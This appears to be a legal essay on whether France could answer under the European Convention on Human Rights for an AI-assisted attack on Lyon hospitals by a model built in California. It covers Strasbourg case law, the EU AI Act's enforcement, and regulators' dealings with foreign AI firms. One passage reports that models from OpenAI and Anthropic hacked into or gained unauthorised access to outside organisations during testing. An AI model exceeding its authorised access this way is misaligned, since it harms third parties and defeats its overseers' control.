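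No known judgment applies the formula from the Transdniestrian cases to AI, with a company in California in place of the separatist region, and the fit is poor. Those cases concern what remains of a state's duty when it has lost control of the place where the victims are. France still governs Lyon, so it owes the patients there the ordinary duty in full. It has no authority over a foreign company on foreign soil, and never had any. Moldova was also trying to recover powers that belonged to it, whereas France would be asking another sovereign state to use its powers differently.

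The formula still helps rebut a state's claim that it could do nothing because it did not control the developer. Even a government that could not send police into the area had to do what it lawfully could, so a government with a working state and a large economy can hardly make that claim. In *Catan*, Moldova could not remove the cause of the harm, so it spent money on protecting the people affected. A state that cannot change a model can similarly fund hospitals' defences against an attack carried out with it.

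The diplomatic part of the formula is the least certain to apply here. In *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany must seek international action on climate change because no state can solve the problem alone. It based that duty on an article of the German constitution that protects the natural foundations of life, and the Convention has no such article. The Strasbourg Court might expect France to raise a serious danger with Washington, but it is unlikely to assess how hard French diplomats pressed.

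*Petrović* is a better precedent, because Croatia had full control of its territory when the three mothers asked it what had happened to their newborn children. They suspected hospital staff had stolen the babies between 1986 and 1994 and given them up for adoption. The hospital in Vukovar had sent two of the babies across the border to Novi Sad in Serbia, where doctors said they had died. Croatia argued that the Serbian hospital was responsible for explaining what had happened.

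The Court examined what Croatia could have done "within the limits of its own territorial sovereignty". The authorities could have found out what happened to the babies before they left Croatia, whether someone had moved them for a reason other than treatment, and whether a network had operated on Croatian soil. They could also have asked Serbia for help. They did almost none of this because prosecutors considered the possible crimes too old to pursue. The Court found a breach of Article 8.

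Applied to Lyon, this reasoning separates the danger France can deal with at home from the danger it needs others' help to address. The parallel isn't exact, because the suspected abductions began in Croatia and continued abroad, while the danger to Lyon begins abroad and ends in France. The Court also declined to decide whether Croatia should have demanded more from Serbia, since the mothers had remedies in Serbia and could bring a Convention complaint against it. The families in Lyon could not bring such a complaint against the United States. That might persuade the Court to expect more of France, but it has not said that a state's duty grows when no other state can be held to account. In addition, a seven-judge Chamber decided *Petrović*, and a request to refer the case to the Grand Chamber followed.

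### What the authorities knew or ought to have known

A state is not at fault for failing to prevent a danger it had no reason to know about. This rule was one obstacle for the families of three passengers on flight MH17, who complained that Ukraine should have closed the airspace over its eastern war zone.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine closed the airspace in stages. In June 2014 it barred civil aircraft below about 7,900 metres, because it believed the separatists had only shoulder-launched missiles with a range of 4,500 metres. After a military transport plane was shot down at 6,500 metres on 14 July, Ukraine raised the limit to 9,750 metres. Three days later MH17 was flying just above that limit, at about 10,060 metres, when a missile that could reach 24,000 metres hit it. The missile came from a Russian-supplied Buk launcher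 that had arrived only the night before.

In January 2026 the Court unanimously declared the complaints inadmissible because the relatives had not first asked the Ukrainian authorities to examine them. It therefore did not decide whether Ukraine should have closed the airspace completely. The relatives had argued that foreigners could not use Ukrainian remedies, but Ukrainian law allowed them to. The families in Lyon would also have to seek a remedy in France before applying to the Court.

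The Court thought that national investigators were better placed to work out what officials should have inferred from the earlier attacks, at a time when those officials were considering several explanations. It also refused to speculate about whether Ukraine knew or should have known that the separatists had the launcher. A French government could make a similar argument if attackers used a model the day after its developer released it.

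*Ioppa* also restates a demanding test, under which the authorities must have known, or been in a position to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of "an identified individual". Nobody could have identified the patients in Lyon in advance. But the test is for cases about protecting a particular person, and the Court does not always apply it where a danger threatens the public at large. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Svrtan v. Croatia*, a man with an alleged history of drinking, violence and illegal gun ownership accidentally shot a twelve-year-old boy. The Court could not say that the authorities should have foreseen a risk to that boy, but it still found a breach because they had failed to act promptly on serious allegations that the man had illegal weapons.

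The Court took a similar view of a more ordinary hazard in July 2026. Matrix Chambers' *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine* (2026) reports that a train killed a ten-year-old boy near Irpin station in 2016, at an unofficial crossing that local people had used for years. The Court found that Ukraine had breached the right to life because the authorities knew the crossing was dangerous and had not taken reasonable measures.

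Published evaluations make it hard for a state to claim it did not know of a danger, as medical journals did in the Maltese asbestos case. Developers and government institutes test models for abilities such as finding weaknesses in software, and they often publish the results. If such a report showed in March that a model could help an unskilled person break into hospital networks, French officials could hardly say in September that the danger was unknown. The government could learn from the report what kind of attack to prepare for, but not who was going to attack Lyon or when. That is probably enough for the regulatory duty and too little for the test in *Ioppa*.

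Some evaluations would carry more weight than others. In the Swiss case, the Court gave particular importance to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate, explaining that independent experts prepare them and that the body has rigorous procedures for choosing literature, reviewing drafts and correcting errors. A developer's report on its own product lacks most of these safeguards. If the developer admits to a danger, the report may be convincing because the admission is against the company's interest, but a finding of no danger would be a weak excuse for a ministry that had made no enquiries of its own.

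The question of knowledge is harder when a Californian company keeps its evaluations to itself, because France cannot know the results. However, "ought to have known" can cover facts that a diligent authority would have discovered, so the Court might ask whether French officials had requested the results or tested the model themselves through an ordinary account.

People who complain before an attack has happened may also lack standing. The Court rejected the four Swiss women's complaints because none had shown that she was exposed intensely enough to the effects of climate change. Only the association's complaint succeeded, under rules on standing that the Court designed for climate cases. A hospital patient who merely fears an AI-assisted attack would probably fail for the same reason as the four women.

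### Would it have helped, and was it too much to ask?

The Court used its "real prospect" test of causation to reject Switzerland's argument that its own efforts would be a drop in the ocean.

Families have to meet this test for each measure they say was missing, which would be hard for some measures. If they say France should have pressed the Californian developer to block requests connected with hospital attacks, France would reply that the attackers could have switched to another company's model. If they say France should have restricted sales of the model to French customers, France would reply that the attackers may have been in a different country. Neither reply would always succeed, because a measure only has to limit the harm, and an attack that takes a week longer to prepare may give a hospital time to install a software update. But the evidence that a measure would have helped would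 often be thin. The test would be easier to meet for an offline copy of the patient records, which would have been available to doctors whatever model the attackers used and wherever they were.

The state can also argue that a measure would have imposed a disproportionate burden. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court gave states little latitude over whether to aim for carbon neutrality, because they had already agreed on that aim, but wide latitude over how to reach it. Governments have not agreed on a target for AI risk, so a court would probably leave France considerable latitude over both the level of safety and how to achieve it.

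In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, a climate case summarised in the Council of Europe's *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (2026), the Court held in December 2025 that Article 8 did not entitle an environmental group to one specific measure, a ban on selling fossil fuels. This suggests that families could not succeed merely by showing that France had not banned a model.

The other ruling, *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, came in October 2025. The Court held that before a state takes a decision affecting the climate, it must assess the consequences adequately, in good time, in good faith and on the best available science. Norway had issued oil exploration licences after an incomplete assessment, but the Court found no breach of the Convention because nothing indicated that postponing the climate assessment was inadequate in itself. France does not license AI training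 in California, so there may be no French decision of this kind to challenge. But French authorities decide whether to connect hospital equipment to outside networks and buy AI systems for public hospitals, and they could assess the risks before each decision.

A human rights claim against a government that already has a serious legal framework is hard to win. In 2021, the English High Court refused to let campaigners challenge the United Kingdom's climate policy, and the judge called the existence of a legal framework an "insuperable problem" for their claim under Article 2. The Swiss judgment qualifies this, since Switzerland also had a framework but lost because of gaps in it. The Court still left Switzerland to choose its own remedy. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that the Committee of Ministers, the body of government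 representatives that supervises compliance, considered implementation still insufficient and asked Switzerland for another report in 2026.

### The attack on Lyon, part by part

The Court wrote its list of what safety rules must cover with fixed sites in mind. The table applies that list to variant A, in which a company builds and hosts the model in California, and compares France's position with the powers it would have over a dangerous site in France.

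| Part of the duty | At a site in France | What France can do itself in variant A | What it can only demand | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Refuse a permit | Decide which models public hospitals may buy; set conditions for sales in France | Test results before release | Forbid training in California |
| Setting up | Fix a safe distance from homes | Require hospitals to separate vital equipment from outside networks | Safeguards built in before launch | Redesign the model |
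| Operation | Order a gas-extraction system | Require offline backups, emergency plans and drills | Refusal of dangerous requests; closure of attackers' accounts | Switch off the servers |
| Security | Require a fence | Set and enforce security rules for hospital computers | Protection of the weights against theft | Guard the data centre |
| Supervision | Send inspectors | Inspect hospitals; test the model through an ordinary account | Usage records, internal tests and incident reports | Enter the company's offices without American consent |
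| Public information | Warn the neighbours | Warn hospitals and the public; publish its own findings | Early notice of newly found dangers | Publish what nobody has told it |

For a tip in France, the state would have the authority to order every measure in the second column. In variant A, it can only demand the measures closest to the source. The law may give a demand force if the company does business in France, though how well such laws work is a separate question. A company with no customers or assets in Europe could ignore the demand.

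Most of what France can do itself concerns hospitals. A hospital has a fixed address, a manager and a permit, and running one is an activity in which life is at stake. The families might therefore do best to treat running the hospital, rather than the model, as the dangerous activity that France had to regulate. They could then complain that the security rules were inadequate or unenforced, without proving anything about how the developer trained or tested its model. The model would still be evidence of what kind of attack officials should have expected.

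Such rules would consist of ordinary measures that a state can take without help from the foreign developer. A ministry can require hospitals to install software updates within a fixed time and to keep copies of patient records that an intruder cannot reach. It can make sure that ventilators and infusion pumps keep working when the network fails. An emergency plan would tell staff how to prescribe drugs on paper and which other hospitals could take intensive care patients. Inspectors would have to check that these measures were in place, since the Court has repeatedly held that rules serve little purpose if nobody enforces them.

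Warnings need no foreign cooperation either. In its case law on pollution, the Court has noted a duty to release information about an imminent threat "immediately and without delay" where the information would let people protect themselves. If the French cybersecurity agency learned on a Friday that criminals were using a particular model against hospitals, it should not wait until the following week to warn the hospitals. As at Ümraniye, however, a warning alone would not be enough, because a hospital that cannot afford to replace its computers can do little about the danger.

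The Swiss judgment suggests that domestic measures such as securing its hospitals would not give France a complete defence against the patients' claims. The Court treated reducing emissions as a state's primary duty and adapting to a hotter climate as a supplement, and it said that failing to reduce emissions would be enough for a breach, whatever the state had done to adapt. But Switzerland could cut its own emissions by passing laws. For a model built in California, adaptation is the part that France controls, so it probably makes up most of what the Convention requires of France.

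A state probably still has some duty to act on the source of the danger. France could easily ask the developer for its test results, report attacks to it, or raise a known danger with the American government, and a state that did none of these things after a clear warning would struggle to justify its inaction. It is uncertain whether that failure alone would be a breach. If French hospitals had followed sound rules, inspectors had enforced them and the attack succeeded anyway, the families could complain only that France had not pressed a foreign company or government hard enough. The Court is not known to have found a state in breach of Article 2 for that reason.

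## What can European states do about a foreign developer?

France can ask a Californian company to share its test results or close an attacker's account, but the company can ignore the request unless refusal carries a penalty. European law allows fines and, as a last resort, the removal of a model from the market. The Court judges a state on the measures within its power, so how well these penalties have worked against foreign companies affects how much the Court could expect of France.

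### The EU AI Act

The main instrument is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in all 27 member states. According to *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. A Californian developer with customers in Lyon therefore has to comply even if it has no office or server in Europe. A developer that offers its model only to Americans probably does not have to comply, although criminals could still use that model against a French hospital.

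Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it offers a model there, though some open models are exempt. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the authorities' questions, and must resign and inform them if the developer breaks the rules. This gives officials a contact in Europe, but the representative may be an outside firm that works for several developers, so the developer itself may have no assets there to seize.

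Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk" and identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Their providers must:

- test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the risks it poses across the Union
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

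In the Lyon case, France could request most of these things but not require them. For a model on the EU market, they are legal duties, though the European Commission enforces them, not France.

The Commission acts through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the provider must give them access, if necessary to the source code. The Commission can then call for changes. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's official text, allows it to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

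Officials in Brussels can only request that a provider act, because they cannot switch off a server in California themselves. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the EU's amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed many of the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A French hospital will therefore wait longer for some of the Act's protection against faulty AI in its equipment. The National Law Review notes that the duties of general-purpose model providers stayed on their original timetable.

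The amendments also moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office alone now oversees AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model is one example.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests are a preliminary step that may or may not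 lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI had acknowledged that during security testing its models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic had said that its models, also during tests, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

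On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a recall to particular incidents. A month later, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

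Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models misbehaved during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission has the least power over a model when its developer may not yet know what the model can do.

As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers, but four months is a short time for such an investigation. Staffing is a more lasting difficulty. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 can read documents and commission tests, but it could hardly examine every major release before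 customers start using it.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so British officials cannot use the AI Act. The UK may still benefit indirectly if a developer makes its model safer to comply with the Act and sells the same version there.

No known British statute gives a regulator comparable powers over advanced models. The government relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers and has often obtained early access this way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the institute helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before the model's launch in June.

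However, a developer can decline voluntary testing, and the institute cannot delay a release it considers dangerous. The regulatory duty requires a state to have rules and apply them. A British government that relied on voluntary testing could therefore show that it knew about a model's risks, but would find it harder to show that it had regulated them.

Britain has binding laws on related subjects that reach foreign companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the service. The Act covers some chatbots, but Parliament wrote it to deal with harmful content, not the wider capabilities of AI models.

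### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Before the AI Act applied, data protection authorities were the fastest European regulators to act against AI companies. They enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Although OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models and did not check the age of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it required, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after it had published fuller privacy information, given people a way to object to the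 use of their data for training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age.

The Garante tried again with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, where it came from and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

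DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before Italy's order against the company, but people in Italy could still use the chatbot through its website. The order was therefore much less effective than the one against OpenAI. DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, which no such order could affect.

In June 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to the Apple and Google app stores as illegal content because DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. Apple and Google have European subsidiaries and much to lose in Europe, so they are easier to pressure than a developer in Hangzhou.

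DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which opened a separate case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case about six months later, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. One possible reason for the different result is that a clearer warning costs little to add, whereas the Garante's objections concerned how the company handled data.

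These orders show that a European authority can act within days, but none of them dealt with danger to life. Data protection law lets an authority act only on personal data, so a model that helped criminals break into hospitals could comply fully with the GDPR.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has collected billions of photos from the internet, many of them of Europeans, and sells a search tool that lets police identify a person from a photo of their face. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In 2023 the French authority fined it another €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with an order to stop collecting the data of people in France and delete what it held.

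No authority is known to have collected any of this money, which totals more than €95 million. Clearview has no office in the Union and says it has no customers there. It called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable.

It is probably right about enforcement. A Dutch court could order the seizure of Clearview's assets in the Netherlands if there were any, but courts generally do not collect another country's penalties. Most American states have laws that let their courts recognise foreign money judgments, but these laws normally exclude fines. The Dutch authority has therefore considered holding the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could risk arrest when travelling to Europe if prosecutors took it up.

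The United Kingdom fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of the legislation. On 7 October 2025, the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that a private company does not acquire a foreign state's immunity by selling to that state's police, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the United Kingdom, even if its customers did the monitoring. The case then went back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's other arguments.

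The ruling helps British regulators because it confirms that their law can apply to a company with no British office or customers. But it concerns only the power to make rules. If Clearview loses the rest of its appeal and still does not pay, the British authority will have the same difficulty collecting the fine as the Dutch authority.

People in the United States have had more success against Clearview. In March 2025 an American judge approved a settlement that gave class action members a 23% stake in the company. The stake was then worth an estimated $52 million. The court had power over the company and its assets.

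### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in its first month, some in software used by European banks and governments. No EU institution could see the findings. The British AI Security Institute was able to test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

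Pressure on Anthropic grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have access, and the company declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission announced it would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

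Anthropic offered ENISA access to an advanced AI security model after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on security arrangements. Heise adds that one issue was how much the company could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin,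 2026) reports that some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview version, while ENISA was shut out.

The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A spokesman attributed this to "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not receive the latest version, Mythos 5.1.

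ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic's announcement. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic, so the episode is weak evidence that those powers work.

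The powers also might not have helped in April, even if they had been in force, because they apply to models on the EU market and Anthropic had given this one mainly to American organisations. A developer that doesn't offer a dangerous model to European customers may therefore avoid European inspection.

The American order shows how much more a host state can do. A letter from the US government led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide within about a day, while the EU spent months negotiating for permission to test one. The Court would have to consider this difference when assessing what France could have achieved on its own.

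### What gives an order force

OpenAI changed ChatGPT for the Garante because it wanted to keep its Italian users and the changes were manageable. Clearview had nothing comparable to lose. Most large AI developers are closer to OpenAI's position, because they sell to European companies and governments and expect to continue. Many also have European offices, with staff whom officials can question and bank accounts from which a court can collect a fine.

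European states can also inspect servers on their territory. An inspector with a warrant can, for example, enter a French data centre and secure the records of who used a model. But if the developer finds the inspections too burdensome, it can serve French customers from another country, so customers are a more lasting source of influence than servers.

Even this influence is limited, because a developer has a reason to leave if an order costs it more than the European market is worth. Its departure may not make anyone in Europe safer. If the Commission had forced the Californian model in the Lyon case off the EU market, attackers abroad could still have used it, while French hospitals would have lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Withdrawal works best when the danger comes from customers' own use of the model, for example when a hospital relies on a model that recommends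 the wrong doses.

Individual governments also have less influence than the Union. A company might give up the Norwegian or Portuguese market more readily than the Union's market of 450 million people. The Court would probably more readily expect a small state to work with others than to threaten a developer alone.

### Objections from Washington and from developers

The US government objects that European digital rules single out American companies and amount to a tax on their success. Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that America would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. Ten days later, President Trump signed a memorandum proposing tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations he considered unfair.

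The dispute has continued as the EU enforces its laws. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and by January it was investigating X's chatbot Grok while the US government pressed the EU to roll back its digital rules (Euronews, 2026).

Some companies object to foreign jurisdiction itself. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued the regulator in an American court. It argued that British law could not restrict what an American company publishes in the United States. AI developers have mostly accepted that European law applies to what they sell in Europe, but have disputed what it requires. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, saying that it created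 legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it.

The Commission replies that every government may regulate its own market, and that the same rules apply to European companies. The second point has some support, since the AI Office also sent its requests to companies in Europe and Asia, and the French developer Mistral has signed the code. The heaviest duties do fall largely on American companies, but mainly because they build most of the largest models.

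The two sides exchanged roles in June 2026, when the Commission responded to the US order against Anthropic by complaining that American export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that if finding one narrow way around a model's safeguards were generally enough to justify a recall, nearly all new releases would stop. A developer could make the same argument against a recall ordered by the EU.

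The Court has not decided whether the threat of tariffs can excuse a government's failure to act against a foreign developer. A government might argue that acting would have started a trade war and eliminated thousands of jobs. The Court might give this some weight when considering whether a particular safety measure was too great a burden, but it would be a poor excuse for asking no questions at all about a known danger.

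### Blocking and freedom of expression

If a developer ignores every order, a state can tell internet providers to block its service. The Convention limits this because Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers".

In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecommunications authority said it could do so only by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted the website. The block also cut off a doctoral student from his own site, which he used for his academic work. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 10 because Turkish law did not authorise blocking a whole service and the Turkish courts had not considered the effect on other users.

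*Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) concerned a website about electronic publishing that shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed folk stories. When the authorities blocked the address, both sites became inaccessible. The Court again found a breach, because Russian law did not require officials to check whether they were blocking other websites and gave the owner no effective way to challenge the block.

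On the same day, the Court decided *Engels v. Russia*, about a web page that described tools for bypassing internet filters. The Court compared such technology to a printing press, which can produce a school textbook or an extremist pamphlet. The comparison also fits a general-purpose AI model, because blocking one would cut off millions of users, very few of whom plan to attack a hospital.

These judgments do not prohibit blocking. Article 10 allows restrictions for public safety and the prevention of crime if they have a clear basis in law and are necessary and proportionate. A French block on a model would be easiest to defend if a statute authorised it, officials had good evidence of a serious danger, narrower measures had failed, and a court could review the order quickly. Asking the developer to refuse certain requests or close particular accounts is narrower than blocking the service,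 so a state would normally have to try that first.

A developer could also complain in its own name, because the Convention protects companies as well as individuals, whatever their nationality. An American developer could bring a case against France at the European Court of Human Rights if France fined or blocked it.

### When the state acts through the EU

France might argue that it is not responsible for any failure to control the Californian developer, because the AI Act leaves enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models to the Commission. The EU is not a party to the Convention, so if this argument succeeded, nobody would be answerable in Strasbourg. The Court closed most of that gap in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), after Ireland had seized an aircraft leased by a Turkish airline because an EU regulation on sanctions against Yugoslavia required it. The Court held that states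 may transfer powers to an international organisation, but remain responsible under the Convention for what their own authorities do to comply with the organisation's rules. If the organisation's protection of rights is at least equivalent to the Convention's, the Court presumes that a state acted lawfully when it did only what those rules required, unless the protection in the particular case was manifestly deficient. The guide by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights calls this the "principle of equivalent protection".

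The presumption applies only where EU law left the state no choice, and French authorities still control most of the measures that would protect French hospitals. French market regulators may also ask the Commission to use its powers against a provider when their own work requires it. If they knew that a model was helping criminals attack hospitals and never asked, the presumption would probably not protect France, because EU law had not prevented them from asking.

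## If a model runs in one country and is used in another, where does the activity take place?

The AI Act applies to a foreign developer that sells in Europe, wherever its computers are. Article 1 of the Convention, however, normally requires that the events behind a complaint took place on the territory of the state concerned. A company that hosts a model may have its managers in California, its computers in Sweden and a customer in Portugal, and that customer may harm someone who lives in Kenya.

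### The places in a hosted service

A request to a hosted model travels over the internet to a data centre, where chips hold a copy of the model's weights and use it to calculate the answer. A large provider keeps copies in several data centres and can send the next request to a different one, possibly in another country. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks as well as answering questions, its output includes commands to open a web page, fill in a form or run a program, which a separate computer may execute.

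| Place | What happens there | What it means for someone harmed in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Company's seat | Managers choose the safeguards and the release date | The state can regulate the company, but registration alone is a weak link with people abroad |
| Training cluster | Chips produce the weights | The work may have ended months before the harm |
| Stored weights | Copies of the files sit on disks | The state can require protection against theft |
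| Server | Chips calculate the answer | This is the best candidate for an event on the state's territory |
| User | Someone writes the request | The user's state can investigate and prosecute |
| Victim | Someone dies or suffers other harm | The victim's own state has jurisdiction |

The Court does not have to choose one of these places. The guide by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights cites a 2019 judgment on complaints against both Russia and Ukraine, in which the Court accepted that an applicant may complain against several states about one series of cross-border events. Each state then answers for the events on its own territory.

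A company's registered seat is unlikely to settle where the activity takes place. In *Arlewin v. Sweden* (2016), a defamation case, the Court relied on a programme's strong connections with Sweden, although the broadcaster was registered in Britain. The Grand Chamber's 2025 decision in the case of the South African runner Caster Semenya also suggests caution about relying on a seat. She had challenged rules on testosterone levels before a private sports tribunal with its seat in Switzerland. The Court found no territorial link between Switzerland and the athlete, the rules or their effects on her, apart from the legal proceedings there. However, the federation that made the rules had its headquarters in Monaco, so the case is not direct authority on a company that makes harmful decisions at its own head office.

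### Messages searched in the United Kingdom

Two cases about electronic surveillance make the server a more promising basis for jurisdiction. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two researchers, one living in the United States and the other in Germany, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that British intelligence agencies had intercepted and searched their communications. The British government argued that interference with privacy cannot be separated from the person who suffers it, so any effects had occurred where the two men were, outside British territory.

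The Court rejected this. In an earlier case about British bulk interception, it had held that the main interference with a sender's or recipient's rights comes when officials search, examine and use the messages. The British agencies did all of that in the United Kingdom. The Court added that it had always located an interference with a possession where the possession was, wherever its owner was. If police search a flat in London while the owner is on holiday in Spain, the search still takes place in London.

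The researchers were therefore within British jurisdiction under the ordinary territorial rule, although neither of them lived in the UK. They did not need any of the exceptions that the Court developed for soldiers and police officers abroad. *UK's secret surveillance of overseas targets within Convention jurisdiction* (2023), a note by the London barristers' chambers Brick Court Chambers, predicts that the ruling will have lasting significance.

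### Phones hacked from a server in France

EncroChat was an encrypted mobile phone service popular with criminals. More than 66,000 of its handsets were in circulation across 122 countries, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning France* (2024). As part of criminal proceedings in Lille, French investigators hacked the phones remotely and copied their data. They used a Trojan, according to *EncroChat*, a chronology of the litigation in the journal *eucrim*. France then gave British police the data on users in the United Kingdom.

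In *A.L. and E.J. v. France*, the applicants complained about the hacking and the sharing of data. France replied that the facts fell outside its jurisdiction. The Court disagreed, because French investigators had carried out the operation from French territory, under the authority of French judges and prosecutors, and had launched the hack from a server in France. The Court reached this conclusion even though some of the operation's effects were on handsets abroad and the authorities identified the British users only later. The Court still rejected the applications, because the applicants had not first used a remedy available in the French courts.

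This decision goes further than *Wieder* because the British agencies searched messages they already held in Britain, whereas the French investigators copied data from phones in other countries. The Court relied on where the investigators and their server were. If only the location of the phone had mattered, the interference with a phone in Manchester would have taken place in the United Kingdom. The Court also noted that nobody had claimed the copied data were stored outside France, so part of the interference clearly took place there.

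### Why a death is harder to place than a message

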